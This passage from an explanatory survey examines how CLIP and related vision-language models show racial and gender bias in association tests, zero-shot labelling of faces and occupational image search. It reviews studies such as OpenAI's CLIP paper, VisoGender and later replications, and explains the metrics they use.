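The words came from two psychological theories about how people judge others, and covered traits such as warmth, competence and political outlook. For each picture, Hausladen and colleagues calculated

Δ = similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" − similarity to "a photo of a person"

or the same with another adjective, and averaged over several phrasings. The subtraction matters because the plain prompt is not equally close to all groups. Asian women had a significantly higher similarity to it than the other groups, and Black men a significantly lower one.

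To compare the features, they sampled pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature and recorded the difference between their values of Δ. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of eight groups of adjectives. Changing the starting face while keeping everything else, including race and gender, the same made the largest difference. Smiling made a larger difference than age, and lighting made about as much difference as age (p = 0.06). In general, the effects of age, gender and race were about the same size as those of expression, lighting and pose. An uncontrolled difference in how two groups pose for photographs could therefore be mistaken for a bias or hide one.

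Some of these features distort an association test more than others. Better lighting raised a face's similarity to positive and negative adjectives together (correlation 0.93), perhaps because it made the face easier to read. A test that subtracts similarity to negative words from similarity to positive words cancels most of this effect. Smiling brought faces closer to positive words and moved them away from negative ones, so subtraction makes its effect larger. Expression is therefore a greater risk than lighting in comparisons that use images from Flickr or Google, such as MMBias or the pictures of professionals. The tests of American identity and mixed-race faces are safer because everyone in the Chicago photographs they use has a neutral expression.

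Race, gender and age still mattered with everything else held constant. Images of Black women stood out most, as they were further from the words for competence than those of any other group when smiling least, and closer than any other when smiling most. Their association with competence also declined steeply with age, while it declined less for White women and stayed roughly constant for men.

In FairFace and UTKFace, where expression and lighting vary freely, the groups overlapped much more and the age pattern for Black women disappeared. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled photographs can hide bias. The result also means that this bias may be small in everyday pictures compared with everything else that affects the similarity.

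The study is limited because it tested one CLIP model, the faces of different groups differed slightly in brightness, and it varied age with only one facial expression. Evidence from more models supports the broader finding that CLIP forms human-like impressions from faces. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues examined 43 CLIP models and found that the more widely people share such an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it.

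### What an association score predicts

Zero-shot classification and image search use the same similarities as the association tests, so a strong association should affect both. *Vision Language Models Performing Zero Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It reports that CLIP recognises some concepts better when they appear with women and others when they appear with men. These gaps paralleled gender associations in word2vec, an older set of word embeddings learned from text alone, so an association can indicate which group a model will work less well for.

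The effect size is less informative about how often the model's answer will change. It measures the gap between groups relative to the spread of the scores, while a classifier's answer depends on the gap itself and on how close the competing descriptions' scores are. Suppose clothing lowers the lead of "angry woman" over "woman" by 0.01. With CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a drop from 0.03 to 0.02 lowers the probability of "angry woman" from 95% to 88%, and the answer stays the same. A drop from 0.005 to −0.005 lowers it from 62% to 38% and reverses the answer, even though the effect size could be identical in both cases.

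In the objectification study, Wolfe and colleagues used a program that relies on CLIP's ViT-B/32 to write 1,000 captions for each picture. The captions partly matched the results of the association test. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partially clothed. The difference was greatest for anger, which also had the largest effect size for strongly expressed emotions in that model. Happiness words also became rarer, although the association test had found no significant effect for them.

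The mismatch is clearer in BLIP. In its embeddings, the sentence about immigrants was more closely associated with Black, Latino and Asian faces than with White ones, with effect sizes of −1.50, −1.38 and −1.03. BLIP's answers to "Is this person an American?" excluded these groups in the reverse order, with "yes" for most Black and Latino volunteers and almost no Asian ones. The sentence about patriotism favoured White faces most strongly over Asian ones, but the effect size was only 0.56, compared with 0.32 for Black and 0.29 for Latino faces. Wolfe and Caliskan used differently fine-tuned versions of BLIP for the two tasks, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, from the association scores alone, one would expect BLIP to exclude Black and Latino people about as often as Asian people.

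## Zero-shot classification of people

Classification tests count the answers a model gives, whereas association tests compare similarities. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, reported several classification tests. In one of the simplest, CLIP had to decide whether a FairFace picture showed a man or a woman. It was right more than 95% of the time for both genders in every race group. Radford and colleagues considered this weak evidence of fairness, because a company could cite high accuracy to justify a face recognition system that still harms some groups more than others. They therefore added labels that no picture of a face should receive.

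### Crime and animal labels

The main test used 10,000 FairFace pictures and 21 labels. Fourteen labels each combined one of the seven race groups with a gender. The other seven were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures one of the four non-human labels. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the male pictures and 9.8% of the female ones. The table shows the percentages by race, and its last column is the sum of the other two.

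| Perceived race | Crime label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label about 14% of the time (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%), compared with less than 8% for every other group. This error repeats an old racist insult, and it is consistent with OpenAI's report of a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

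CLIP assigned crime labels most often to White and Indian faces, less often to Black faces, and almost never to East Asian faces. Web captions in LAION-400M show a different pattern. Girrbach and colleagues found that crime words appeared less often than expected with White people, and more often with Black and Middle Eastern people. OpenAI trained CLIP on other data, which may explain some of the difference, but the order also depends on the list of labels.

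### How one more label changes the answer

CLIP gave harmful labels most often to young people. It gave about 18% of people up to the age of 20 a crime label and 14% a non-human one. About 12% of people between 20 and 60 received a crime label. All fourteen harmless labels described men or women, so none fit a picture of a small child well. Radford and colleagues repeated the test with "child" added to the list. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received a crime or non-human label.

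| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

With the same model, adding the new label removed most of the harmful answers for young children and half of those for teenagers, but made little difference for adults.

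In an invented example, CLIP compares one picture of a seven-year-old boy with four labels. A softmax at CLIP's temperature of about 0.01 converts the similarities into probabilities.

| Label | Similarity | Probability without "child" | Probability with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino man | 0.22 | 25.9% | 1.7% |
| Suspicious person | 0.23 | 70.5% | 4.7% |
| Animal | 0.20 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Child | 0.26 | – | 93.4% |

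CLIP labels the boy a suspicious person if the list of labels leaves out "child". Adding "child" changes the answer to "child", although the picture's similarity to "suspicious person" is still 0.23. Two developers could therefore use the same model on the same picture and get different answers, one harmful and one correct, because they chose different labels. Radford and colleagues call this choice of labels class design. It matters more for CLIP than for older classifiers because anyone can write a new list in a minute.

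An added label can also make the results worse. In a test on 515 surveillance images, CLIP chose the right description of a scene from at least six options 91.8% of the time. When Radford and colleagues added a description that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added description 40.7% of the time. A shop owner who asks CLIP to tell shoppers from shoplifters is giving it similarly close labels, since the two may look almost the same in a single picture. Longer lists of labels also lower accuracy, but less sharply. CLIP named the right celebrity in 59.2% of pictures when it had 100 names to choose from, and in 43.3% when it had 1,000.

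### What a choice without "none of these" can show

CLIP has to return one of the labels on the list, so the answer "criminal" only means that the other labels fit the picture less well. Suppose two men both have a similarity of 0.22 to "criminal". The first is White and has a similarity of 0.21 to "White man", so CLIP labels him a criminal. The second is East Asian and has a similarity of 0.26 to "East Asian man", so he gets that label instead. CLIP associates both men equally with crime, but the harmless label fits the second man better.

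Something like this probably happened in OpenAI's test. When the task was only to name a person's race, zero-shot CLIP was right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. A simple classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's image embeddings recognised 93.4% of the White faces, so the problem was the text label, not the embeddings. Wolfe and Caliskan's work on unmarked people suggests that "White" is a poor match even for White faces, so "criminal" can score higher more easily. This doesn't explain the high rate for Indian faces, because CLIP rarely matched them to the plain "a photo of a person" in Wolfe and Caliskan's study.

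Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, provide further evidence that crime labels don't always reflect an association with crime. They added 15 extra labels, one at a time, to ordinary lists of races, ages, genders or occupations. The extra labels included insults such as "liar", compliments such as "genius" and neutral words such as "person". On FairFace, CLIP and two other models gave nearly all of these labels to White and Black faces at high rates. Sun and colleagues suspect that these groups are overrepresented in the training data. A race label that matched the faces poorly would have the same effect, because almost any added label would score higher. In either case, a high rate for "criminal" is hard to interpret without the rates for other labels.

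Comparing the harmful labels with one another avoids part of this problem. In OpenAI's test, Black, White and Indian faces each received a harmful label between 30% and 32% of the time. But 47% of the harmful labels for Black faces were non-human, compared with 24% for Indian faces and 18% for White ones. Non-human and crime-related labels both had to score higher than the same race labels, so a weak race label can't easily explain why CLIP chose "gorilla" over "criminal". OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence that CLIP associates Black people with apes or other animals than that it associates White people with crime.

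A classifier built with such labels gives the same wrong answers whatever the cause, so the forced choice is a realistic test of a carelessly designed system. Measuring what CLIP associates with each group requires additional information, such as the similarity of each face to each label, or the results when the list includes a neutral option like "person".

### Labels for members of Congress

Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on clear photographs of members of the US Congress, each with the person in the centre, and it identified everyone's gender correctly. They then used two much longer lists of labels. One contained 300 occupations, and the other combined all the labels that the image taggers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. The researchers kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, first 4% and then 0.5%, rather than only the most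 probable one.

With the list of occupations and the 4% threshold, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

A lower threshold includes labels with similarities further below that of the top label. In this invented example, "lawmaker" has a similarity of 0.28 and a probability of 40% for both a congresswoman and a congressman. At a temperature of 0.01, a label's probability is divided by 2.7 for every 0.01 its similarity falls below 0.28.

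| Label and person | Similarity | Probability | Passes 4% | Passes 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Executive", man | 0.26 | 5.4% | yes | yes |
| "Executive", woman | 0.25 | 2.0% | no | yes |
| "Nanny", woman | 0.24 | 0.7% | no | yes |
| "Nanny", man | 0.23 | 0.3% | no | no |

The two people's probabilities differ by one percentage point for both occupations. At a 4% threshold, only the gap for "executive" is visible, because the man gets the label and the woman doesn't. At 0.5%, both people get "executive" and only the gap for "nanny" is visible. A lower threshold can therefore hide a difference, but it usually reveals more because it admits more labels. At most 25 labels can reach 4%, while up to 200 can reach 0.5%. "Nanny" and "mobster" are poor matches for an official portrait, so they appear only near the bottom of the list.

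CLIP's associations with gender persist in these labels even when the people pictured have the same job, but a typical user might not see those associations. A program that displays only the highest-scoring label would return "lawmaker", and Radford and colleagues note that the labels were of lower quality at the 0.5% threshold. The low threshold matters more for a system that stores many labels per picture and lets people search them.

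The combined list from the commercial taggers produced differences at the higher threshold too. CLIP gave women more labels for hair and general appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", and gave men more labels for high-status occupations, such as "executive" and "doctor". The only occupations it gave more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter" and "newsreader", which all refer to people who appear on screen, and "judge". "Judge" is an exception to the pattern for high-status jobs, but with so many labels, one exception could easily be due to chance.

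When Radford and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5% for this list, the labels most typical of men also became words for appearance, such as "suit", "tie" and "necktie". They suggest this happened because "executive" and "military person", which no woman had received at 4%, now went to both women and men, as "executive" does in the invented example. But the appearance words typical of women remained uncommon for men.

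Many of the appearance labels were probably accurate, such as "blonde" for a congresswoman with blonde hair. The bias is in which accurate details CLIP selects, since labels about hair could describe men too. The choice of labels may have contributed, because the list included labels from Google's tagger, which earlier research had found also described women more by their looks. But CLIP chose from the same list for everyone, so the list alone can't explain why it labeled women and men differently.

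### Objects beside women and men

A person's gender can also affect how well a model recognises other things in the picture. The 2023 study that found gender gaps similar to those in word2vec tested models on classifying images, finding objects in them, and outlining objects pixel by pixel. Every model performed differently on some concepts depending on the perceived gender of the person shown with them.

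Average accuracy over all concepts can hide gender gaps on individual ones. Suppose a model recognises bicycles in 90% of pictures with men and 70% of those with women, and umbrellas in 70% and 90% respectively. If both objects are equally common, its average accuracy is 80% for each gender, but someone using it to find pictures of cyclists will miss 30% of those with women and 10% of those with men.

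The study also found gender differences in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in about 80% of the cases in which its highest probability is 80%. Calibration matters when a program acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person. For example, a photo archive might accept every label with a probability of 80% or more. If 85% of the accepted labels are correct for pictures with men but only 70% for pictures with women, the error rate is twice as high for women. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the errors but could leave a difference between the groups. The archive would notice this difference only if it checked the accepted labels separately for women and men.

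### Repeating the tests on newer models

OpenAI's findings are about models from 2021. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared training sets of different sizes by repeating a zero-shot bias experiment from the original CLIP paper with open copies of CLIP. In *Data Matters Most* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver ran a similar test on OpenAI and OpenCLIP models with 10,954 FairFace pictures.

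To compare groups, they used a measure called Max Skew. For two groups it is

larger rate / smaller rate − 1

In OpenAI's original test, CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of pictures of males and 9.8% of pictures of females, so the value would be 16.5/9.8 − 1 = 0.68, meaning that males received these labels 68% more often. For race, Al Sahili and colleagues averaged the values for all pairs of groups. The table shows their results for four models, each trained on about 400 million image-text pairs.

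| Model | Crime labels | Non-human labels | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 8% | 0% | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 13% | 0% | 0.23 | 5.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 6% | 1% | 0.45 | 1.64 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 3% | 0% | 2.18 | 2.76 |

Every model still assigned crime labels, and the gaps between groups remained. Non-human labels almost disappeared, but they were just as rare in OpenAI's own 2021 models, so the drop from the original 4.9% can't be credited to progress. It more likely comes from the design of the test, such as the list of labels or their wording. The choice of pictures matters too. On PATA, a benchmark whose pictures also show people's surroundings, the two OpenAI models gave crime labels to only 3% and 5% of the pictures, while both OpenCLIP models gave them to 8%.

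Two weaknesses of Max Skew make these gaps hard to compare with the original ones. It has no direction, so a value of 2.18 could mean that either men or women received more crime labels. It also becomes very large when one group's rate is close to zero. The percentages in OpenAI's table would give a race gap of about 4.5, and three-quarters of that comes from the six pairs that include East Asian faces, whose rate was 1.3%. The new results therefore confirm that CLIP-type models still treat groups unequally, but not that the same groups receive the most crime labels.

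Non-human labels were far more common in a test that used a different list of labels. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used faces from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries who had stated their own age and gender. The labels were the 1,000 ImageNet classes plus "people" and "face". A result counted as harmful if most of the model's top five labels were on a list of 18 primates, pigs and cockroaches.

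OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave harmful results for 57.5% of the women and 27.5% of the men. BLIP-2, a newer model that also learns to write captions, gave them more often for men (45.7%) than for women (33.6%). Every model gave harmful results more often for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. The rate for darker skin was more than three times as high with CLIP (72.9% and 21.6%) and more than six times as high with BLIP-2 (44.5% and 6.7%).

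The high percentages are partly a product of the labels. Besides "people" and "face", only a few of the 1,002 labels refer to people, such as "groom" and "scuba diver", and these don't suit an ordinary face. Even a model that ranks "people" and "face" first has to fill the other three places in its top five with labels that don't fit, most of which name animals or objects. A monkey's face looks more like a human face than a bus does, and three monkey labels in the top five are enough for a harmful result. The test therefore can't show how often CLIP would mistake a person for an animal if it had better options. But CLIP chose from the same labels for every face, and the large gap by skin tone agrees with OpenAI's finding for Black faces. The gap is also unlikely to come only from unlucky video frames, because Hazirbas and colleagues found 245 people for whom CLIP's largest model gave a harmful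 result in every video they appeared in.

*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared SigLIP 2, a more recent family of CLIP-type models from Google, with three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. SigLIP 2 showed smaller gaps between groups for words about power and warmth, such as "powerful" and "trustworthy", but it kept the crime associations of the English model, and these became stronger in Xhosa, a language with few web captions. All four multilingual models had larger gender gaps than their English-only counterparts. Some of the differences between languages may come from the prompts, because Al Sahili and colleagues used a language model to translate them and checked only a few of the translations.

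Newer models also tend to make fewer errors in some tasks where gender is a misleading cue. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, including SigLIP 2, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on the worst-performing group in the hair-colour test. But the 2021 models are still in use, and even a simple task like telling women from men can go wrong when the picture shows less of the face.

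*Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified gender in pictures from a set of 11,299 smartphone photographs. When the whole face was visible, the model correctly classified 97.6% of the men and 93.7% of the women. When only the area around the eyes was visible, it correctly classified 98.8% of the men but 54.9% of the women, and classed the rest of the women as men. A picture of someone's eyes matches neither "man" nor "woman" well, and with no third option, a small lean towards "man" is enough to decide the answer. OpenAI's high accuracy on full faces may therefore not hold for women who wear masks or are partly hidden in a crowd.

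## Occupations in image search

Unlike a classifier, which labels each picture, a search engine returns a page of pictures, and that page can suggest that doctors are men even if every picture shows a real doctor. Image search had this problem before CLIP. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) measured it in Google's results from July 2013, which provide a baseline for later models.

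### Google's results and what they did to viewers

Kay and colleagues downloaded the first 100 image results for each of 96 occupations and had three crowd workers label the people in each picture. The researchers dropped occupations whose results were hard to label, such as firefighter (many dark silhouettes) and hairdresser (many pictures that also showed a client). They compared the results for the remaining 45 with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

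The share of women in Google's image results was close to their share of the workforce, with two small differences. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted curve predicts about 45% women in the pictures (confidence interval 39% to 48%). The results also slightly exaggerated stereotypes, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06). Both effects increase the share of men pictured in jobs held mostly by men, but they roughly cancel out in jobs held mostly by women.

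Raters also found that the pictures showed people of an occupation's majority gender as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. Many of the pictures of female construction workers, for example, were sexualised caricatures. The ratings may reflect the raters' own stereotypes as well as the pictures.

To test the effect on viewers, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people a page of eight pictures with a manipulated gender balance, and then asked again. The first estimates were fairly accurate (R² = 0.72). The second followed this equation, with all values as fractions:

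new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women on the page

Someone who first guessed 30% would on average answer 31.5% after a page with no women, and 38.5% after a page with only women. The effect is small, but it came from a single page. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could shift beliefs further, as some researchers believe television does. They did not test this, and participants gave their second estimate right after seeing the page.

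### How CLIP fills the first page

A search service built on CLIP computes the embeddings of all its pictures in advance. When a user types "a photo of a doctor", the program sorts the pictures by similarity to the query and shows the top K, such as the top ten. Only the order matters, so a tiny difference in similarity can decide which of two pictures appears.

Suppose an archive holds 500 pictures of male doctors and 500 of female doctors. The men's pictures have an average similarity to the query of 0.25 and the women's 0.24, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The groups overlap so much that a random picture of a woman scores higher than a random picture of a man 36% of the time. But the first ten results come from the top end of the curves, above a similarity of about 0.293, where there are about eight men and two women.

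The effect is larger in larger archives, because the top ten images come from further out on the curves. The table uses the same similarities and equal numbers of women and men.

| Pictures of doctors in the archive | Men in the top ten |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | about 8 |
| 100,000 | about 9 |

Real similarity scores may not follow a bell curve this far from the average, so these numbers are only a guide. But they show why a gap that looks negligible in an association test can largely determine who appears on a page of search results.

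### Scoring a page of ten results

Suppose that six of the ten results for "a photo of a doctor" show only men and two show only women. Of the other two, one shows a man and a woman together and one shows an empty consulting room. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, count the last two as neutral and leave them out. The page's score is then

(men − women) / (men + women) = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5

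Bias@10 is the average of this score over all queries. It runs from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), and 0.5 means that 75% of the pictures with a gender label show men. Because scores can be positive or negative, opposite stereotypes can cancel out. If "doctor" scores 0.5 and "nurse" scores −0.5, their average is 0. Bias@10 therefore measures whether a model favours one gender overall, not how strongly it stereotypes individual jobs.

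MaxSkew compares each group's share of the results with a target share. For a group A it starts from

Skew(A) = ln ( actual share of A / target share of A )

and takes the largest value among the groups. In the example, men make up 75% of the labelled pictures and women 25%. With a target of 50% each, the skew is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 for men and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.41. If the target were 70% men, it would be only 0.07. (The Max Skew that Al Sahili and colleagues used for crime labels is a different measure, which needs no target.)

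Not all researchers calculate these measures the same way. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses the largest skew regardless of sign, which would be 0.69 for this page. MaxSkew can't be negative when the target shares add up to 100%, so chance alone can make it positive. If a coin toss decided the gender in each of ten pictures, only about a quarter of pages would have exactly five women and five men.

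### Queries without gender

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on MS-COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of photographs that people captioned for research. They used the captions as queries after removing or replacing every word that revealed gender. For example, "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet", and "a female surfboarder" became "a surfboarder". They labeled a picture male if at least one of its original captions had a masculine word and none had a feminine one, and female if the reverse was true.

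The table shows the results for CLIP and for SCAN, an older model trained only on pictures and captions from the collection in question.

| Pictures searched | CLIP, Bias@1 | CLIP, Bias@5 | CLIP, Bias@10 | SCAN, Bias@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| MS-COCO, 5,000 | 0.077 | 0.175 | 0.213 | 0.248 |
| Flickr30K | 0.115 | 0.315 | 0.359 | 0.396 |

On the smaller MS-COCO set, CLIP's Bias@10 corresponds to 6.4 men for every ten pictures with a gender label, according to Wang and colleagues. On Flickr30K, the figure is nearly seven. The values for Bias@1 are lower, but a query scores 0 when its only result is a neutral picture, which pulls the average towards 0. With ten results, the formula ignores neutral pictures. The lower values therefore do not mean that the first result is fairer than the rest.

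Bias@10 fell when the MS-COCO set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 pictures, the opposite of the example with doctors. The MS-COCO queries describe specific scenes, such as someone on a moped on a dirt road. A larger collection probably contains more pictures that match the scene, so CLIP returns fewer that merely show a person.

These numbers do not measure how much of the skew comes from CLIP. The correct result for a query is the picture that the caption described. If more of the captions described men, even a perfect search engine would rank a man first more often than a woman. SCAN was about as skewed without being trained on CLIP's web captions, which also suggests that much of the skew comes from the collections.

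Few of these queries name an occupation, so Wang and colleagues also used the Google pictures from Kay's study, which people had labeled by gender. For each of 100 occupations, they compared the job title's average similarity to pictures of men with its average similarity to pictures of women. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.0111, about the same as in the doctor example. Telemarketer, chemist and housekeeper had some of the largest gaps.

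Part of this gap is probably noise. Suppose an occupation has 95 pictures of men and 5 of women, and similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02. Even if CLIP associated the job equally with both genders, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.007, because there are only five pictures of women. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor and Dandekar (2025) compared pictures of faces with phrases about occupations and activities. They checked for this kind of noise by swapping gender labels to estimate how large the associations would be by chance.

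The quality of the pictures is another problem. If the women in the results for "construction worker" are mostly caricatures, CLIP may rank them lower because they do not look like construction workers rather than because they are women.

### What the archive contributes

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) separates the model's bias from the imbalance of the pictures it searches. If 70% of an archive's pictures show men and the ranking ignores gender, about seven of the first ten results will still show men.

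They tested CLIP on the pictures of 45 occupations from Kay's study and a second set of Google results for 96 occupations. Their measure is like Bias@100 but uses the absolute value for each query, so opposite stereotypes don't cancel out.

| Pictures searched | CLIP | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 45 occupations, gender | 0.623 | 0.637 |
| 96 occupations, gender | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| 96 occupations, skin tone | 0.500 | 0.417 |

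On the first set, CLIP was no more skewed than random selection. The random pictures probably came from each occupation's own Google results, since a draw from the whole set would score close to its overall imbalance, which Kong and colleagues put at about 0.4. If so, a search engine that found only the right pictures for each job would also score about 0.64. On the second set, CLIP was somewhat more skewed than random selection, especially for skin tone.

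Kong and colleagues also found that CLIP gave pictures of men higher similarities to "engineer", which they attribute to the model. But most pictures of engineers in such a set probably show men, so an accurate model would produce the same pattern. Their other evidence for the role of the archive is clearer. After they used an existing method to remove gender information from the embeddings, the scores for most occupations clustered around 0.4, the imbalance of the whole set. The ranking no longer depended much on gender, but the results still contained more men.

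### VisoGender

To measure the bias that the model itself adds, researchers need an archive with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) provides one, with 690 pictures of people in 23 occupations. For each occupation, ten pictures show one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and twenty show two people, such as a doctor with a patient. The two-person pictures are split equally among the four combinations of perceived gender. Hall and colleagues left out some occupations because such pictures are rare. For example, they could not find five usable pictures of a female plumber with a male client.

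In the first task, the model chooses between two captions for one picture, such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". The correct pronoun is the one that fits the doctor. The table gives the average accuracy for women and men, followed in brackets by the accuracy for women minus that for men, in percentage points.

| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
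|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (14) | 79% (18) | 36% (35) |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 96% (7) | 77% (42) | 44% (32) |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 84% (27) | 80% (26) | 46% (33) |

All three models were more accurate for women. When the two people differed in gender, the models did worse than guessing. CLIP averaged 36% with a gap of 35 points, so it was right for about 54% of the female professionals and 19% of the male ones, choosing "her" for about four out of five men pictured with a woman. CLIP seems to favour "her" whenever a woman is visible and to have trouble telling which of the two people is the doctor.

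In the second task, a search, the model ranks the 20 two-person pictures for an occupation against a neutral query, such as "the doctor and their patient". Half of them show a male professional, so a ranking unrelated to gender would have an average Bias@10 of zero. Hall and colleagues also split the pictures at random 3,000 times to see what chance would produce.

| Model | Bias@10 | MaxSkew@10 |
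|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Random splits | 0.00 | 0.15 |

CLIP's Bias@10 corresponds to an average of 5.8 men and 4.2 women in the top ten. It is more than three standard deviations above the random average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker for the OpenCLIP models, at 2.3 standard deviations for the one trained on LAION-400M and 1.7 for the other. The random splits score almost as high on MaxSkew as the models do, so the MaxSkew values are weak evidence of bias. CLIP's Bias@10 also depended on the wording of the query, falling to 0.10 when the patient was named before the doctor.

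In VisoGender, the top ten make up half of the twenty pictures, so a similar gap in a large photo library could have a much greater effect than the skew of 0.16 measured there. In the example with doctors, a gap of 0.01 put about six men in the top ten from an archive of twenty pictures and about eight from an archive of 1,000.

CLIP can favour "her" in the first task and men in the second because the first compares two captions for one picture, while the second compares many pictures for one caption. If "her" were a slightly better match for every picture, CLIP would choose it more often in the first task, but the ranking of pictures for "their" would stay the same. Researchers therefore can't use a model's bias in one task to predict its bias in the other.

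Hall and colleagues also checked whether the skew follows the gender makeup of the US workforce. For CLIP and both OpenCLIP models, occupations with more men had slightly higher Bias@10, but the correlation was not significant. With only 23 occupations, a correlation must reach about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Newer models and other languages

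Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to occupational search, though most test something slightly different. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined whether association scores predict search results. In one experiment, they measured how much closer each of 1,000 pictures of Black women was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words for each picture from a list of about 20,000, and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 such analyses with three models, the correlation between associations and search results averaged 0.83, and was higher for larger and better-performing models.

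A high correlation is expected because both measures use the same similarities. Pictures with more negative associations also retrieve more negative words, but this does not show how many women will appear in a search for "engineer". The experiments used words for social groups and for pleasant or unpleasant things, not job titles.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) addresses occupations more directly. It reports a preliminary search for reference pictures similar to pictures of workers whose gender is unclear, using image embeddings from newer models that can also answer questions. For florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of the most similar reference pictures showed women, while for construction workers almost none did. When the models had to name a gender, however, they tended to answer "male" even for the florists and teachers.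 A search system built on the embeddings could thus have a different bias from a chatbot built on the same model. But the reference pictures showed women indoors in service jobs and men doing physical work outdoors, so the search may have matched the surroundings rather than gender.

A Spanish user searching for a doctor has to choose between "médico" and "médica", and the masculine form can mean either a male doctor or a doctor of any gender. English mostly avoids this problem. In multilingual CLIP models, Al Sahili and colleagues found some of the largest increases in stereotyping in languages with pervasive grammatical gender, though they did not test job titles.

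*BAFIS* (2026) reports that when image generators were given job titles, German prompts led to less gender bias than English ones in most groups of occupations. This does not show what a German image search would return, because a generator creates new pictures and a search engine can only return those in its archive.

Newer generators are not reliably less biased either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76% of the pictures, and SDXL had a stronger gender skew than both the older version 1.5 and the newer version 3. A comparable study would show whether occupational search has improved if it tested current CLIP-type encoders on archives balanced like VisoGender's but much larger.

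### Which target is fair?

Researchers disagree about which target a page of results should meet. Nearly nine in ten nurses in the United States are women, but suppose a photo library has made an effort to include men, so that only 70% of its pictures of nurses show women. The table shows how a page of results with eight women and two men scores against three targets.

| Target | Target share of women | MaxSkew | Overrepresented group |
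|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.47 | Women |
| US workforce | about 90% | 0.69 | Men |
| Library's pictures of nurses | 70% | 0.13 | Women |

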